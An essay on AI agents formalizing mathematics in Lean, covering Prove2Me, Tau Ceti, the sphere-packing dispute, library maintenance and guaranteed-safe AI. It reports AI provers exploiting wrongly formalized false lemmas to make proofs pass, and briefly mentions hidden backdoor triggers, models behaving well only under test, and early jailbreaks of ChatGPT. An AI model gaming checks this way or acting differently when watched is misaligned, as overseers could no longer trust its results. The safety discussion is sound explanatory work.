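The platform gets most of its flexibility from letting a proof import lemmas that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019 through a theorem about cubes in n dimensions. Each of the cube's 2ⁿ corners can be labelled with a different string of n zeros and ones, so that an edge joins two corners whenever their labels differ in exactly one place. Huang's theorem says that any set of more than half the corners includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. On a square, where n is 2, any three corners include one that is joined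 to the other two, so it has more than the required √2 neighbours.

The proof uses a symmetric matrix with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if an edge joins the two corners, and 0 otherwise. An eigenvalue of the matrix is a number λ for which multiplying some non-zero vector by the matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by λ. Huang needs three lemmas:

- With a suitable choice of signs, half of the matrix's 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
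- If one deletes k rows of a symmetric matrix and the matching k columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as big as the original matrix's (k+1)th largest. This is part of Cauchy's interlace theorem.
- For a matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

We now delete the rows and columns of the corners outside the chosen set. There are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of these corners, and the 2ⁿ⁻¹ largest eigenvalues of the original matrix are all √n. By Cauchy's theorem, the remaining matrix still has an eigenvalue of at least √n. It follows from the last lemma that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

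An agent can write this final argument in Lean before anybody has proved the lemmas. The file imports all three lemmas, plus a small one confirming that the matrix matches the edges of the cube. Chen and colleagues call such a file a proof-sketch. Lean checks that the theorem follows from the imported lemmas, and each unproved lemma becomes a separate task. Somebody else's agent can work on Cauchy's theorem without downloading anything about cubes. Once agents have proved all the lemmas, the platform marks Huang's theorem as proved.

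Any lemma can have its own proof sketch, so the agents can keep splitting the work into smaller pieces. In the PFR project, Tao split the proof by hand into lemmas of about five lines.

The ban on editing is essential because a proof-sketch might no longer prove its theorem if somebody changed a lemma it had used. Agents instead correct mistakes by posting a new statement. In the Sensitivity mission, one agent relied on a lemma that lacked a condition for a boundary case, and another agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then posted a version with the condition added, which closed that branch of the proof.

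Proving each statement separately has drawbacks. In its own assessment of the Fermat proof, which Anthropic published, Claude found that roughly two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. The platform also checks each proof only against the statements it imports, so two proofs that each assumed the other's conclusion could in principle both pass. After the Fermat run, the team therefore recompiled every theorem outside the platform, checked that the dependencies contained no loops, and built the whole proof as a single Lean project.

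### Checking a statement without reading Lean

A captain who doesn't know Lean still has to decide whether the Lean statements are right. For this, Prove2Me uses a "read-back", in which a separate agent translates each Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper they came from. The captain then compares the translation with the paper.

Chen and colleagues give an example from a mission on a Paul Erdős problem about writing n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) as a product of different whole numbers larger than n and no larger than some M. In the Lean statement, this is possible exactly when M!/(n!)² is also such a product. The numbers from n + 1 to M that are left out of the first product multiply to M!/(n!)². According to the read-back, the Lean statement did not require the two sets of numbers to be related in this way, and it covered small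 cases such as n = 0 because it assumed only that n is less than M. The captain can then decide whether either point matters.

This is a good way to expose conventions a reader might overlook. An agent that spelled out how Lean subtracts natural numbers would have had a fair chance of catching Karazoupis's false version of Goldbach's conjecture. But a captain who relies on the read-back is trusting another language model, which may describe what such a statement usually means instead of what this one means. Chen and colleagues give no figures on how often read-backs miss a mistake.

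Learning to read Lean may not be much harder. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026), who says he was probably the worst student in his class, reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that his own papers had been formalized correctly.

### Who has taken part

Between mid-June and the end of July 2026, contributors completed several missions on Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues report the size and cost of four of them and compare them with a textbook that another group had formalized using a centrally controlled swarm of agents.

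| Mission | People | Agents | Lines of Lean | Cost | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 3 | 9 | 81,000 | $600 | 16 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 2 | 3 | 55,000 | $400 | 8 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 2 | 6 | 151,000 | $400 | 13 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 1 | 4 | 17,000 | $200 | 7 |
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook, central swarm | Not given | 30,000 | 130,000 | $100,000 | 7 |

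The number of people can be worked out from the costs, since Chen and colleagues counted one $200 monthly subscription per human contributor. The prices are not comparable, because the swarm's figure is an estimate of metered use, while the subscriptions charge a flat rate however much the agents do. The missions also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their data to separate the effect of the models from that of the platform.

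No mission in the table had more than three people, which is important for the claim that agents equip more people. Chen and colleagues don't say whether any of them came from outside the group that built the platform. In a later experiment that was just as small, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions on Prove2Me and took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

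The platform has grown since then. DAPLab counted 186 missions on 9 September, while Prove2Me's undated *Scaling Math Formalization* lists 128 missions, of which 101 are complete. One mission, on the statistics of long simulations, had ten active users. Its captain was Shuze Chen, the first author of the Prove2Me paper, and the captain of the next mission on the page was apparently Kunal Marwaha, another developer. A separate project described on Reservoir invites people to donate AI time to proving theorems, much as SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search for alien signals. It gathered 2,349 verified proofs in less than two weeks from eight people and an uncounted number of agents.

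There is plenty of evidence that a stranger with an agent can contribute, but very little evidence of many strangers contributing. Prove2Me's most impressive result, the Fermat proof, came from one company. A group that never intends to open its project to others can also benefit from an open platform.

Taylor's account is better evidence that AI agents equip more volunteers. In early 2026, he and Jaume de Dios Pont formalized two of their joint papers within a month of trying, and more than a dozen mathematicians in their community have now verified papers in Lean. Lukas Liehr had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines with AI. David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to build a shared library for their field, Banach lattices, and completed the core theory within two months. He then began teaching others to contribute.

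These people had work of their own to formalize, which may be why agents drew them in more effectively than a public list of tasks has drawn in strangers. A volunteer who runs an agent to prove somebody else's lemma adds little, because the organiser could have paid to run one instead. A mathematician with an unchecked paper brings a problem, knows what the formal statements should mean, and cares about the answer. On the present evidence, agents are replacing the people who used to write proofs for others and equipping those who want to check their own work.

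### Tau Ceti and Tao's number theory network

Some projects have dropped human provers but still ask people to take part. The clearest example is Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that supplied the definitions for Axiom's classification theorem. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative are supporting it in its early stages. People write roadmaps for what the library should cover and in what order, and other people review them. AI systems write all the mathematical code and review it using human-written rubrics, which include checks for misstated definitions and for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never hold.

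A contributor installs a program called a worker, connects it to a Claude or Codex subscription and types a command. The worker picks one task, does it and stops. By default, it prioritises repairs and reviews over new mathematics, so the donated computing goes first to the kind of work that overwhelmed Shreyas Srinivas and the other maintainers of the Equational Theories Project. Workers avoid any part of a roadmap that a person has claimed. If a student needs a topic to stay free of other formalizations, the organisers will usually remove material to make room.

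This leaves human contributors with high-level design. The organisers say they need deep expertise in every subject the library covers, and that people are still learning which kinds of roadmap produce good results from AI. According to Reservoir's *TauCeti*, at least one other library, Epsilon Eridani, has copied the arrangement.

Terence Tao's project involves people more closely in the formalization. In 2025 he launched a network for explicit analytic number theory, which replaces "for sufficiently large numbers" with definite figures. For example, the sum of the logarithms of all the primes up to x is close to x. Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky showed in 2022 that once x passes about 10 trillion, the error is less than 0.0000006 times x. Many later results depend on figures like this one, which in turn depend on others, so a numerical mistake can spread from paper to paper, and an improvement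 may take years to reach later results.

In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, Tao (2026) describes the aim of putting all these papers into one Lean repository that works like a "living spreadsheet". If somebody improved one figure, AI tools would adapt the proofs that depend on it and update the rest within hours or days. Three of his students are developing these tools. So far, the tools take several hours to find a working argument and work best when the change is small.

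Tao chose the subject partly because it suits heavy use of AI. The calculations are tedious, many of the intermediate results are not wanted in Mathlib, and the project is unlikely to compete with one led by people. Even so, the project has dozens of contributors, far more than any of the Prove2Me missions in the table.

Their experience shows why a project with capable agents still needs people. The network includes many published results as Lean statements with `sorry` in place of a proof. Some of these statements were false because somebody had formalized them wrongly, and a false assumption can be used to prove anything. The AI systems often exploited them. People usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but they found a few errors only when later, difficult results were also mysteriously easy to prove. On Prove2Me, a false lemma does less damage because any theorem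 that depends on it stays open.

Contributors also found rounding errors in the last digit of many published tables. They now weaken each figure by a small margin, which grows for results further down the chain. An agent could have repaired each table separately, but the margins had to work across the whole network of results.

### The work left for people

According to Chen and colleagues, people still have to choose what to formalize, split a result into milestones, and judge its statements. A mission needs only one captain, and a roadmap needs a few authors and reviewers who know the field. Every mathematician with a paper could be a captain, but they would be running separate projects, unlike the fifty people who worked on the same question in the Equational Theories Project.

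Auditing statements could involve more people in a single project. Readers can work independently, knowing the mathematics matters more than knowing Lean, and a second or third reader adds some protection against errors. A few readers are enough for a theorem with a short statement, such as Fermat's, but for the classification of finite simple groups, an organiser could give the definition of each sporadic group to a different pair of specialists. Projects may also need people to write large numbers of statements. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes the Annals Challenge, an effort to state the theorems of the journal *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean without proving them.

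Crowds are much less suited to designing definitions, because contributors have to agree on one version and need experience to predict which will cause trouble. Muñoz-Lahoz started his library himself before teaching others. Mathlib relies on a few dozen reviewers and maintainers to make these decisions, and its backlog grew from about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025 to over 2,600 by mid-2026. Agents that produce more code will add to that backlog unless they can also take over some of the review, which Tau Ceti is trying to arrange.

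Almost anyone can help pay for the computing, even without mathematical skill, but one rich sponsor could pay for it just as well. The whole Poincaré project cost less than $30,000, which is what 150 people would spend on one month of a $200 subscription. That is still too much for many mathematicians, and FrenzyMath says only some academic institutions could afford it. Tau Ceti expects contributors to pay for the code their agents write, and its organisers worry that this adds a financial barrier to a field that is already hard to enter. They suggest public funding and cheaper open models, but say they are not sure what to do.

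Volunteers who audit statements or write roadmaps also need a reason to, since neither task gives them credit for a theorem. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommended that the profession give credit for taking part in large collaborations. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for subject experts to guide the building of formal libraries, which would give some of these volunteers a recognised role.

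## The case that a verified proof is worth little without a maintained library

By late 2026, AI agents were writing Lean code much faster than Mathlib's volunteers could review it. How much this matters depends on what people want formal proofs for. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody seriously doubted is valuable only if people go on to use the proof. They want mathematicians to be able to generalise a formal theorem, connect it with other fields and improve its definitions. By this standard, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is impressive but "probably has little ongoing value".

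The seven authors, who include Johan Commelin of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, are not opposed to AI. According to Alonso, they estimate that people could formalize most of mathematics within three years. But they think a bad formalization is worse than none, because it could waste millions of dollars and discourage others from doing the job properly.

People who make this case accept that a verified proof without a maintained library is more useful when the result is in doubt. OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is mostly incomprehensible, so people rely on the Lean version to know that the theorem is true. This exception covers a lot of mathematics. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, then had to repair it, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal verification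 was complete by 10 November 2026. It also reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Readers of those papers benefit from the corrections even if nobody reuses Axiom's code. Most new results by AI systems also start out in doubt, so the claim that a proof is worth little without a library applies best to famous theorems that experts have already checked.

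### The sphere-packing dispute

One such theorem concerns how densely equal spheres can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest arrangement in eight dimensions puts their centres on a pattern called the E8 lattice. The spheres then fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about a quarter. She received a Fields Medal in 2022.

Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange in Lausanne, met Viazovska there in November 2023 and thought he could learn her proof by formalizing it. They started the project early the next year. The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the maintainers' account, explains that they kept the code private until June 2025, partly to protect Hariharan's master's thesis. They then opened the project to outside contributors, with a blueprint, a task list and, from October, weekly "packathons" online and in Pittsburgh.

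That autumn a start-up called Math, Inc. told the team that its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s. One was an integral the team had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of this work as pull requests and then stopped writing to the team. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, told Hariharan that Gauss had finished the eight-dimensional proof.

Gauss had taken five days, working from the team's blueprint and about 20,000 lines of existing Lean code. The team checked that Gauss had not changed any definitions or added any axioms, and agreed to a joint announcement in February. Meanwhile, Gauss proved the 24-dimensional case in about 120,000 lines. Auguste Poiroux, who helped launch the company, says it gave Gauss only the original paper for that case.

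The two sides describe the company's silence about its progress differently. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Poiroux says the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it chose Gauss. It later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised to get the whole proof. He admits that the company did not fully consider the consequences, and says he understands why people might think it had kept its progress secret on purpose. Hariharan points out that his team had worked on the proof for two years and had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of it. Avigad and colleagues wrote in October that Math, Inc. had tried to "hijack" the project.

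That word implies an intention for which there is little evidence. The company contacted the team before announcing the work publicly, and Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) says only that the company "helped" verify the results. Jeremy Avigad is also Hariharan's doctoral supervisor and attended the January meeting, so he is not a neutral observer. But the team has a reasonable complaint whatever the company intended. If Math, Inc. had mentioned the test beforehand, the student could have looked for another topic and the volunteers could have worked on something else.

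### Why the team discarded the code

The project's main aims were to understand Viazovska's proof better and build libraries for later work, not to establish the proof's correctness. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how the generated code fell short of these aims. Poiroux is a co-author, so the account does not come only from the volunteers.

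Gauss expanded the project from 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a second pass reduced it to 60,000. Shortening the code was harder than generating it. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss repeated the same patterns instead of turning them into lemmas, and it introduced many small definitions with few or no lemmas about them. It also proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, such as the Fourier transform of a bell curve of one particular width, which can't be used for any other width.

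People also had trouble finding material. On 23 February, in Hariharan's chat thread *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Thomas Browning asked what had happened to an awkward integral, because the two files he associated with it had disappeared. Gauss had replaced them with folders.

The maintainers first planned to clean up the code and asked the community to help. By October, according to Avigad and colleagues, the team had found it better to discard the code and rewrite the formalization, still with a lot of help from AI. So the team objected to the quality of the code, not to the use of AI. In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Hariharan (2026) called the task "canonising a verification".

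Avigad and colleagues say that Gauss's proof contributed nothing to mathematics beyond showing what the technology could do. The joint paper is more favourable. Gauss also proved a general theorem about modular forms, the highly symmetric functions central to Viazovska's argument. The blueprint had mentioned this theorem as a natural extension, but the sphere-packing proof did not need it.

The team's by-products were probably more useful to others. The team defined the Eisenstein series E₂, which is now in Mathlib, and wrote a general tool for simplifying arithmetic with complex numbers. But it duplicated some work, because contributors to another project, on the prime number theorem, had independently proved results equivalent to one of the team's theorems about integrals.

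The decision to discard 60,000 lines of verified code is good evidence that correct code can be nearly useless to a library. But it is one case, from early 2026, and the people who report it already held that view.

### Credit for shared work

A public blueprint and repository let anyone build on a team's work without telling the team. The usual rule that only one person may hold a task at a time binds only those who use the task list. *Sphere Packing in Lean* asks contributors to pass automatic checks and get a reviewer's approval, but this controls only what enters the project's own repository.

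The final step also tends to attract most of the attention. *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, from Viazovska's university, EPFL, credits the team with the blueprint and much of the translation, and Gauss with a "decisive role". This division of credit seems fair, but a student who spent two years writing definitions and lemmas may still look less successful in a job application than whoever finished the proof.

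Harvard CMSA recommends that mathematics departments stop giving most of the credit to the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools could supply the argument with little work. Departments should instead count formalization and the maintenance of crowdsourced projects in hiring and promotion. The report also suggests that large groups list what each person did, as laboratory scientists do. These changes would particularly help the sphere-packing team, most of whom were early in their careers. After the announcement, the volunteers kept holding packathons, and in September one of the maintainers, Seewoo Lee, still described the project as ongoing.

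### What makes code reusable

A formal theorem is easier to reuse if its definitions and assumptions are no narrower than necessary. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives an example from the PFR project, whose original theorem contains the bound 2K¹². Jyun-Jie Liao later reduced the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing a constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. With a formal proof, a person can make that change and use Lean to find any steps that no longer work. Lee thinks the existing code made the improvement quite easy to formalize.

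Choosing a good definition partly means predicting what others will need. In a group, every element has an inverse that works on both the left and the right. Mathlib's definition requires only that the inverse work on the left, because the other rules then imply that it works on the right. Someone showing that a new object is a group therefore has less to prove, and everyone else can still use the inverse on either side.

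Duplicates cause more trouble in Lean than they would on paper. Here are two definitions of a point with whole-number coordinates:

```lean
structure PointA where
  x : Nat
  y : Nat

structure PointB where
  x : Nat
  y : Nat
```

A mathematician would treat `PointA` and `PointB` as the same thing, but they are different types in Lean. A theorem about `PointA` does not apply to `PointB` until somebody writes a conversion between the two and proves that it preserves whatever the theorem is about. If two projects each define the same object, anyone who needs results from both has to do this work.

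Proofs also need maintenance because new versions of Lean and Mathlib regularly break old ones. A 300-line proof that nobody understands is much harder to repair than ten short lemmas with sensible names.

### Moonshine, a test of reuse

In November 2026 two teams tried to reuse one of the largest AI-built proofs, Axiom's classification of finite simple groups, to formalize "monstrous moonshine". This is a surprising connection between the j-function from number theory and the Monster, the largest sporadic group. The j-function has 196,884 as a coefficient, and the smallest space on which the Monster acts non-trivially has 196,883 dimensions. Mathematicians explained the near-match by constructing an algebraic object whose symmetries form the Monster. Axiom's library already had a definition of the Monster and theorems about it.

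In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean*, Popov and Rastelli (2026) first copied Axiom's definitions into their own library, LeanVOA. The copies differed from the originals only in some names, but Lean treated them as new types, so Axiom's main theorem about the Monster did not apply to them. Popov and Rastelli then wrote a separate package that imports Axiom's library unmodified and contains copies of 85 of their own modules, rebuilt on Axiom's definitions. They also had to move their work to the newer version of Lean that Axiom used.

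*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) independently connected the same two libraries. The libraries described a key object, the Griess algebra, in different coordinates, so the project had to prove the two descriptions equivalent.

Both attempts succeeded within weeks of Axiom's announcement, which is evidence that people can build on a huge machine-made proof before anyone rewrites it. However, both teams needed only a few definitions and theorems about one group. Even for these few results, users of Popov and Rastelli's package have to build about 20,000 modules of Axiom's code.

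Guu concludes that the bottleneck is now "the maintainer, not the prover". The new proof depends on a frozen copy of LeanVOA, and nobody has settled who will maintain that copy. Users who upgrade have to check that the definitions still mean the same thing, while those who stay on the frozen copy miss any corrections. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for definitions that people keep building on although nobody has checked what they mean.

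LeanVOA had some of this debt. After an outside reviewer sent a report, Popov and Rastelli listed every type that the library proves to be empty and searched for theorems that assume a member of one. They found 97, none of them a main result, and marked them "vacuous". The kernel had accepted all 97 because any statement is true of every member of an empty type.

### Mathlib's review capacity

A contributor can prove a lemma without knowing that Mathlib already has a more general one. Lean will accept the duplicate, so a reviewer has to recognise it. A poor definition may cause no trouble in the contributor's own file but a great deal of trouble in files they have never opened. Reviewers therefore need to know much more of the library than the part under review.

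*Accelerating mathematics* points out that few people know both Lean and an advanced research field, and that technology companies tend to hire those who do. By mid-2026, Mathlib had a backlog of more than 90 open pull requests for each of its 28 maintainers.

AI agents could easily overwhelm this system. Mathlib grew by roughly half a million lines in the year to October 2026. That autumn, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators had formalized a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations in 414,000 lines and about 48 hours. At Mathlib's pace, reviewing and adding that much code would take ten months, and the Fermat proof would take 26 years. Careful editing would make both proofs much shorter, but even if Armstrong's code shrank to a tenth of its length, reviewing and adding it would still take a month.

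Avigad and colleagues do not want to relax the standards to deal with this. They propose ten values for any formal library, based on Mathlib's own. Alonso's list of them includes public review, general theorems without duplicates, and compatibility with every version of Lean and Mathlib. They also reject accepting bad code to "fix it later", and they set no lower standard for code written by AI.

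Many users do not need to meet these standards. Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide for mathematicians who want to verify their own results, which they distinguish from building a library for others. A mathematician who has checked a paper in Lean can leave the code outside Mathlib and still know that the theorem is true.

### The plan to formalize everything now

Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician, has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project that would put all known mathematics into Lean. He was one of the people from Math, Inc. who first contacted the sphere-packing team. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) supports the plan and reports Lichtman's estimate that it would take about 10 billion lines. Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project and wants universities, AI companies, philanthropists and governments to coordinate the work.

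Asher argues that AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that machines can build only on results that somebody has formalized. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short, but it relies on a branch of number theory that Mathlib did not cover. A Lean version that assumed two results from that branch took about 33,000 lines, while one that proved everything took 1.2 million. Without a shared library, each group may have to formalize the same background again.

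*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) provides some support for this view. The benchmark has 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources, and the AI systems also had to write any missing definitions and lemmas. Their success depended more on how well they wrote these than on the field of mathematics. Better libraries should therefore help AI provers as well as people.

This is also an argument for the kind of library Avigad and colleagues want. Asher hopes for a single library that defines each concept and proves each result only once. He admits that the Fermat code, with its many special cases, would be difficult to build on. So the two sides want much the same thing, but they disagree about how urgently to produce code and how much design and review should come first.

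The sphere-packing case suggests that tidying later may not work, since the team found it easier to start again. But starting again is getting faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic researchers announced on 9 November that they could now do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days for the Fermat proof. If people can replace bad code this quickly, it is less likely to do the lasting damage that Avigad and colleagues fear. People also have less reason to hurry, because code they generate now will probably cost much less to generate next year.

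Code is easy to replace or correct only while nobody else depends on it. Once other projects have built on a definition, changing it means repairing all of them or writing bridges like those in the moonshine proofs. Quanta Magazine describes the formalizations of 26 textbooks that Meta released in May as "riddled with errors". In the autumn, independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's much larger projects, and Commelin called them impressive. AI systems may therefore soon write good library code too, but a project that had adopted Meta's definitions in May would still have had to remove them.

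The plan would also need better software. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine. If build time grew in proportion to the code, building 10 billion lines on the same machine would take nearly six months. Asher lists automated maintenance among the things Lean still lacks at this scale.

### A mathematical commons

Kunal Marwaha, one of Prove2Me's developers, has proposed that mathematicians look after formal mathematics together as a commons. Alonso (2026), in *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»*, outlines three steps: a broad coalition of mathematicians would form, language models would formalize existing knowledge in Lean, and people would organise the resulting network of theorems into modules that others could understand. The proposal makes maintenance more central than a plan that simply aims for 10 billion lines.

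Prove2Me comes closest to testing the second step, because Chen and colleagues designed it so that agents could freely reuse each other's results. Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat proof there, but many of its theorem statements were duplicates, so access to shared results did not prevent duplication. Somebody still has to find the duplicates, choose which version to keep, and update everything that used the others.

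Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, have built a prototype of what the third step might produce. Their website presents a proof of the Weil conjectures, a set of deep results about counting solutions to equations, in layers, so a reader can start with the broad strategy and work down to the details. They built it because AI-written proofs can be painful to read when every step is correct but the motivation is missing. The prototype covers only one group of theorems, and nobody has yet tried to run a coalition of the size Marwaha has in mind.

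### Design and review in a mass collaboration

A project whose only goal is an answer can avoid most of these problems. Most of the Equational Theories Project's theorems would be of no use in Mathlib, but this matters little because later projects have mainly reused its answers and tools.

The sphere-packing team wanted a library, where each contribution affects the people who build on it later. Lean made it easy to verify a stranger's proof, but someone still had to decide whether the project should keep it. More contributors or faster agents mean more of these decisions for the same few maintainers. Organisers can reduce this work by settling the main definitions before inviting contributors. The sphere-packing team did this, and Gauss left those definitions unchanged, but the team still could not use most of what Gauss wrote.

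## Guaranteed-safe AI: which parts strangers could supply

Some AI safety researchers want to use machine-checked proofs to show that an AI system will not cause serious harm. Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove, but here that is much less clear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

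If a safety guarantee is a formal proof, an organiser could divide it into lemmas and accept proofs of them from people nobody has vetted, as Tao did with the proof of the PFR conjecture. Many more people could then work on AI safety. How widely this approach can be used depends on how much of the guarantee is a formal proof.

### The three components

A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The best evidence is a formal proof, called a proof certificate, that anyone can check. If nobody can find a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a reliable upper limit on the probability of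 a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

Without a world model, engineers could prove things only about a system's outputs, for example that a chatbot never prints a certain word. Most harm depends on what happens after the output, so the definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The model can be imprecise, but it should err on the side of allowing for too many possible effects. The specification should also reflect how much risk society will accept, which people would ideally decide by deliberating together.

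Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Improvised tests are level 1, automated attempts to make a system fail are level 4, a formal proof is level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is level 10. They consider level 9 good enough because a small program can check the proof.

### The argument against relying on tests

The case for guarantees starts from the limits of testing. AI companies employ red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave before its release. A red team can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for several months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker can also give a model a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without already knowing what it is. A capable enough model might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

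Test results also depend on assumptions that nobody has written down. Suppose a driverless car covers a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while other people drive as they did during the test. If they become more aggressive around driverless cars, the figure may no longer hold. A world model would make this assumption explicit, so a regulator could challenge it.

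Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Materials also improved, so theory probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Two of their other arguments apply to collaboration between people who don't trust each other. Rival companies or countries could check a certificate for themselves, much as inspections allowed states to sign nuclear treaties. Guarantees might also take less work over time, because people could reuse a good specification and the tools for verifying it, while a thorough set of tests has to be run again for every new system.

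### A heater and its controller

A room heater shows how the components fit together. A controller reads the temperature once a minute and decides whether the heater will be on for the next minute. In the world model, the room warms by at most 1 degree per minute when the heater is on and does not warm when it is off. The controller switches the heater off at 24 degrees or above. The specification requires that a room starting at 25 degrees or below never exceed 25.

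```lean
theorem room_stays_safe (temp : ℕ → ℝ) (heaterOn : ℕ → Prop)
    (start : temp 0 ≤ 25)
    (heats : ∀ n, heaterOn n → temp (n + 1) ≤ temp n + 1)
    (rests : ∀ n, ¬ heaterOn n → temp (n + 1) ≤ temp n)
    (control : ∀ n, 24 ≤ temp n → ¬ heaterOn n) :
    ∀ n, temp n ≤ 25 := by
  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => exact start
  | succ n ih =>
    by_cases h : heaterOn n
    · have cool : temp n < 24 := by
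        by_contra hot
        exact control n (not_lt.mp hot) h
      linarith [heats n h]
    · exact (rests n h).trans ih
```

Here `temp n` is the temperature after n minutes. The lines named `heats` and `rests` are the world model, `control` describes the controller, and the line ending in `:= by` is the specification. The rest is the proof, which shows that if one reading is at most 25, the next is too. If the heater is off, the next reading is no higher. If the heater is on, the current reading must be below 24, and the heater adds at most 1 degree, so the next reading is below 25. The first reading is at most 25 by assumption, so every later reading is too.

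If the real heater adds 1.5 degrees a minute, the assumption `heats` is false for this heater. Lean still accepts the unchanged file, and every step of the proof is still valid. But when the room is at 23.9 degrees, the controller leaves the heater on, and a minute later the room is at 25.4.

If somebody changes the 1 in `heats` to 1.5, Lean will reject the proof, because a room just below 24 degrees could now reach almost 25.5. In general, if the heater adds at most r degrees a minute and the controller switches it off at c degrees, the argument works whenever c + r ≤ 25. Switching off at 23.5 would repair the proof. Switching off at 23 would be safe for any heater that adds up to 2 degrees a minute, so a cautious engineer could leave a margin without knowing the exact rate. Lean can check this reasoning, but not whether the real heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute.

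The model could be wrong in other ways. Sunshine might warm the room while the heater is off, or the sensor might read too low. The specification is also incomplete, since a controller that never turns the heater on would satisfy it even in midwinter. Adding a minimum temperature would require changing the model too, because `heats` gives only an upper limit and so allows a heater that produces no heat.

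Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, the heater's guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9% over a day but only 59% over a year. The real probability is higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an overheated room. But somebody has to estimate ε, because no proof can supply it.

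They also recommend checking the model while the system runs. If a heater took the room from 18 to 19.5 degrees in a minute, contradicting the model, a monitor could switch it off while the room was still cool. A self-driving car can't safely shut down its controller at speed, so it needs a backup system that can bring it to a stop.

### Dividing up each component

The verifier's work is the easiest to share. Once the organisers have fixed the model, the system and the specification, they can post the theorem as an open task in Lean. For a large system, they can first split the theorem. Each part of the system has a guarantee that holds as long as the other parts meet theirs, and a separate proof shows that the guarantees together imply the specification. If the heater's sensor is guaranteed to be accurate to 0.1 degrees, the controller has to switch off at a reading of 23.9 instead of 24.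 One person could prove that these two guarantees imply the specification while another proved that the controller's code does switch off at 23.9.

Somebody still has to decide where to divide the system and what each part should guarantee. For some parts, the right guarantee isn't obvious. For example, nobody can state precisely when a car's vision system is correct, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues cite methods that start from the safety of the whole car and derive what its parts would need to guarantee.

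Strangers could also submit certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easier to check. One kind defines a set of safe states that the system can never leave. For the heater, the set is every temperature up to 25 degrees. The Busy Beaver deciders used the same idea to show that certain Turing machines never halt. When a system is too complicated for people to find such a set by hand, researchers train a neural network to find one, then check the result separately.

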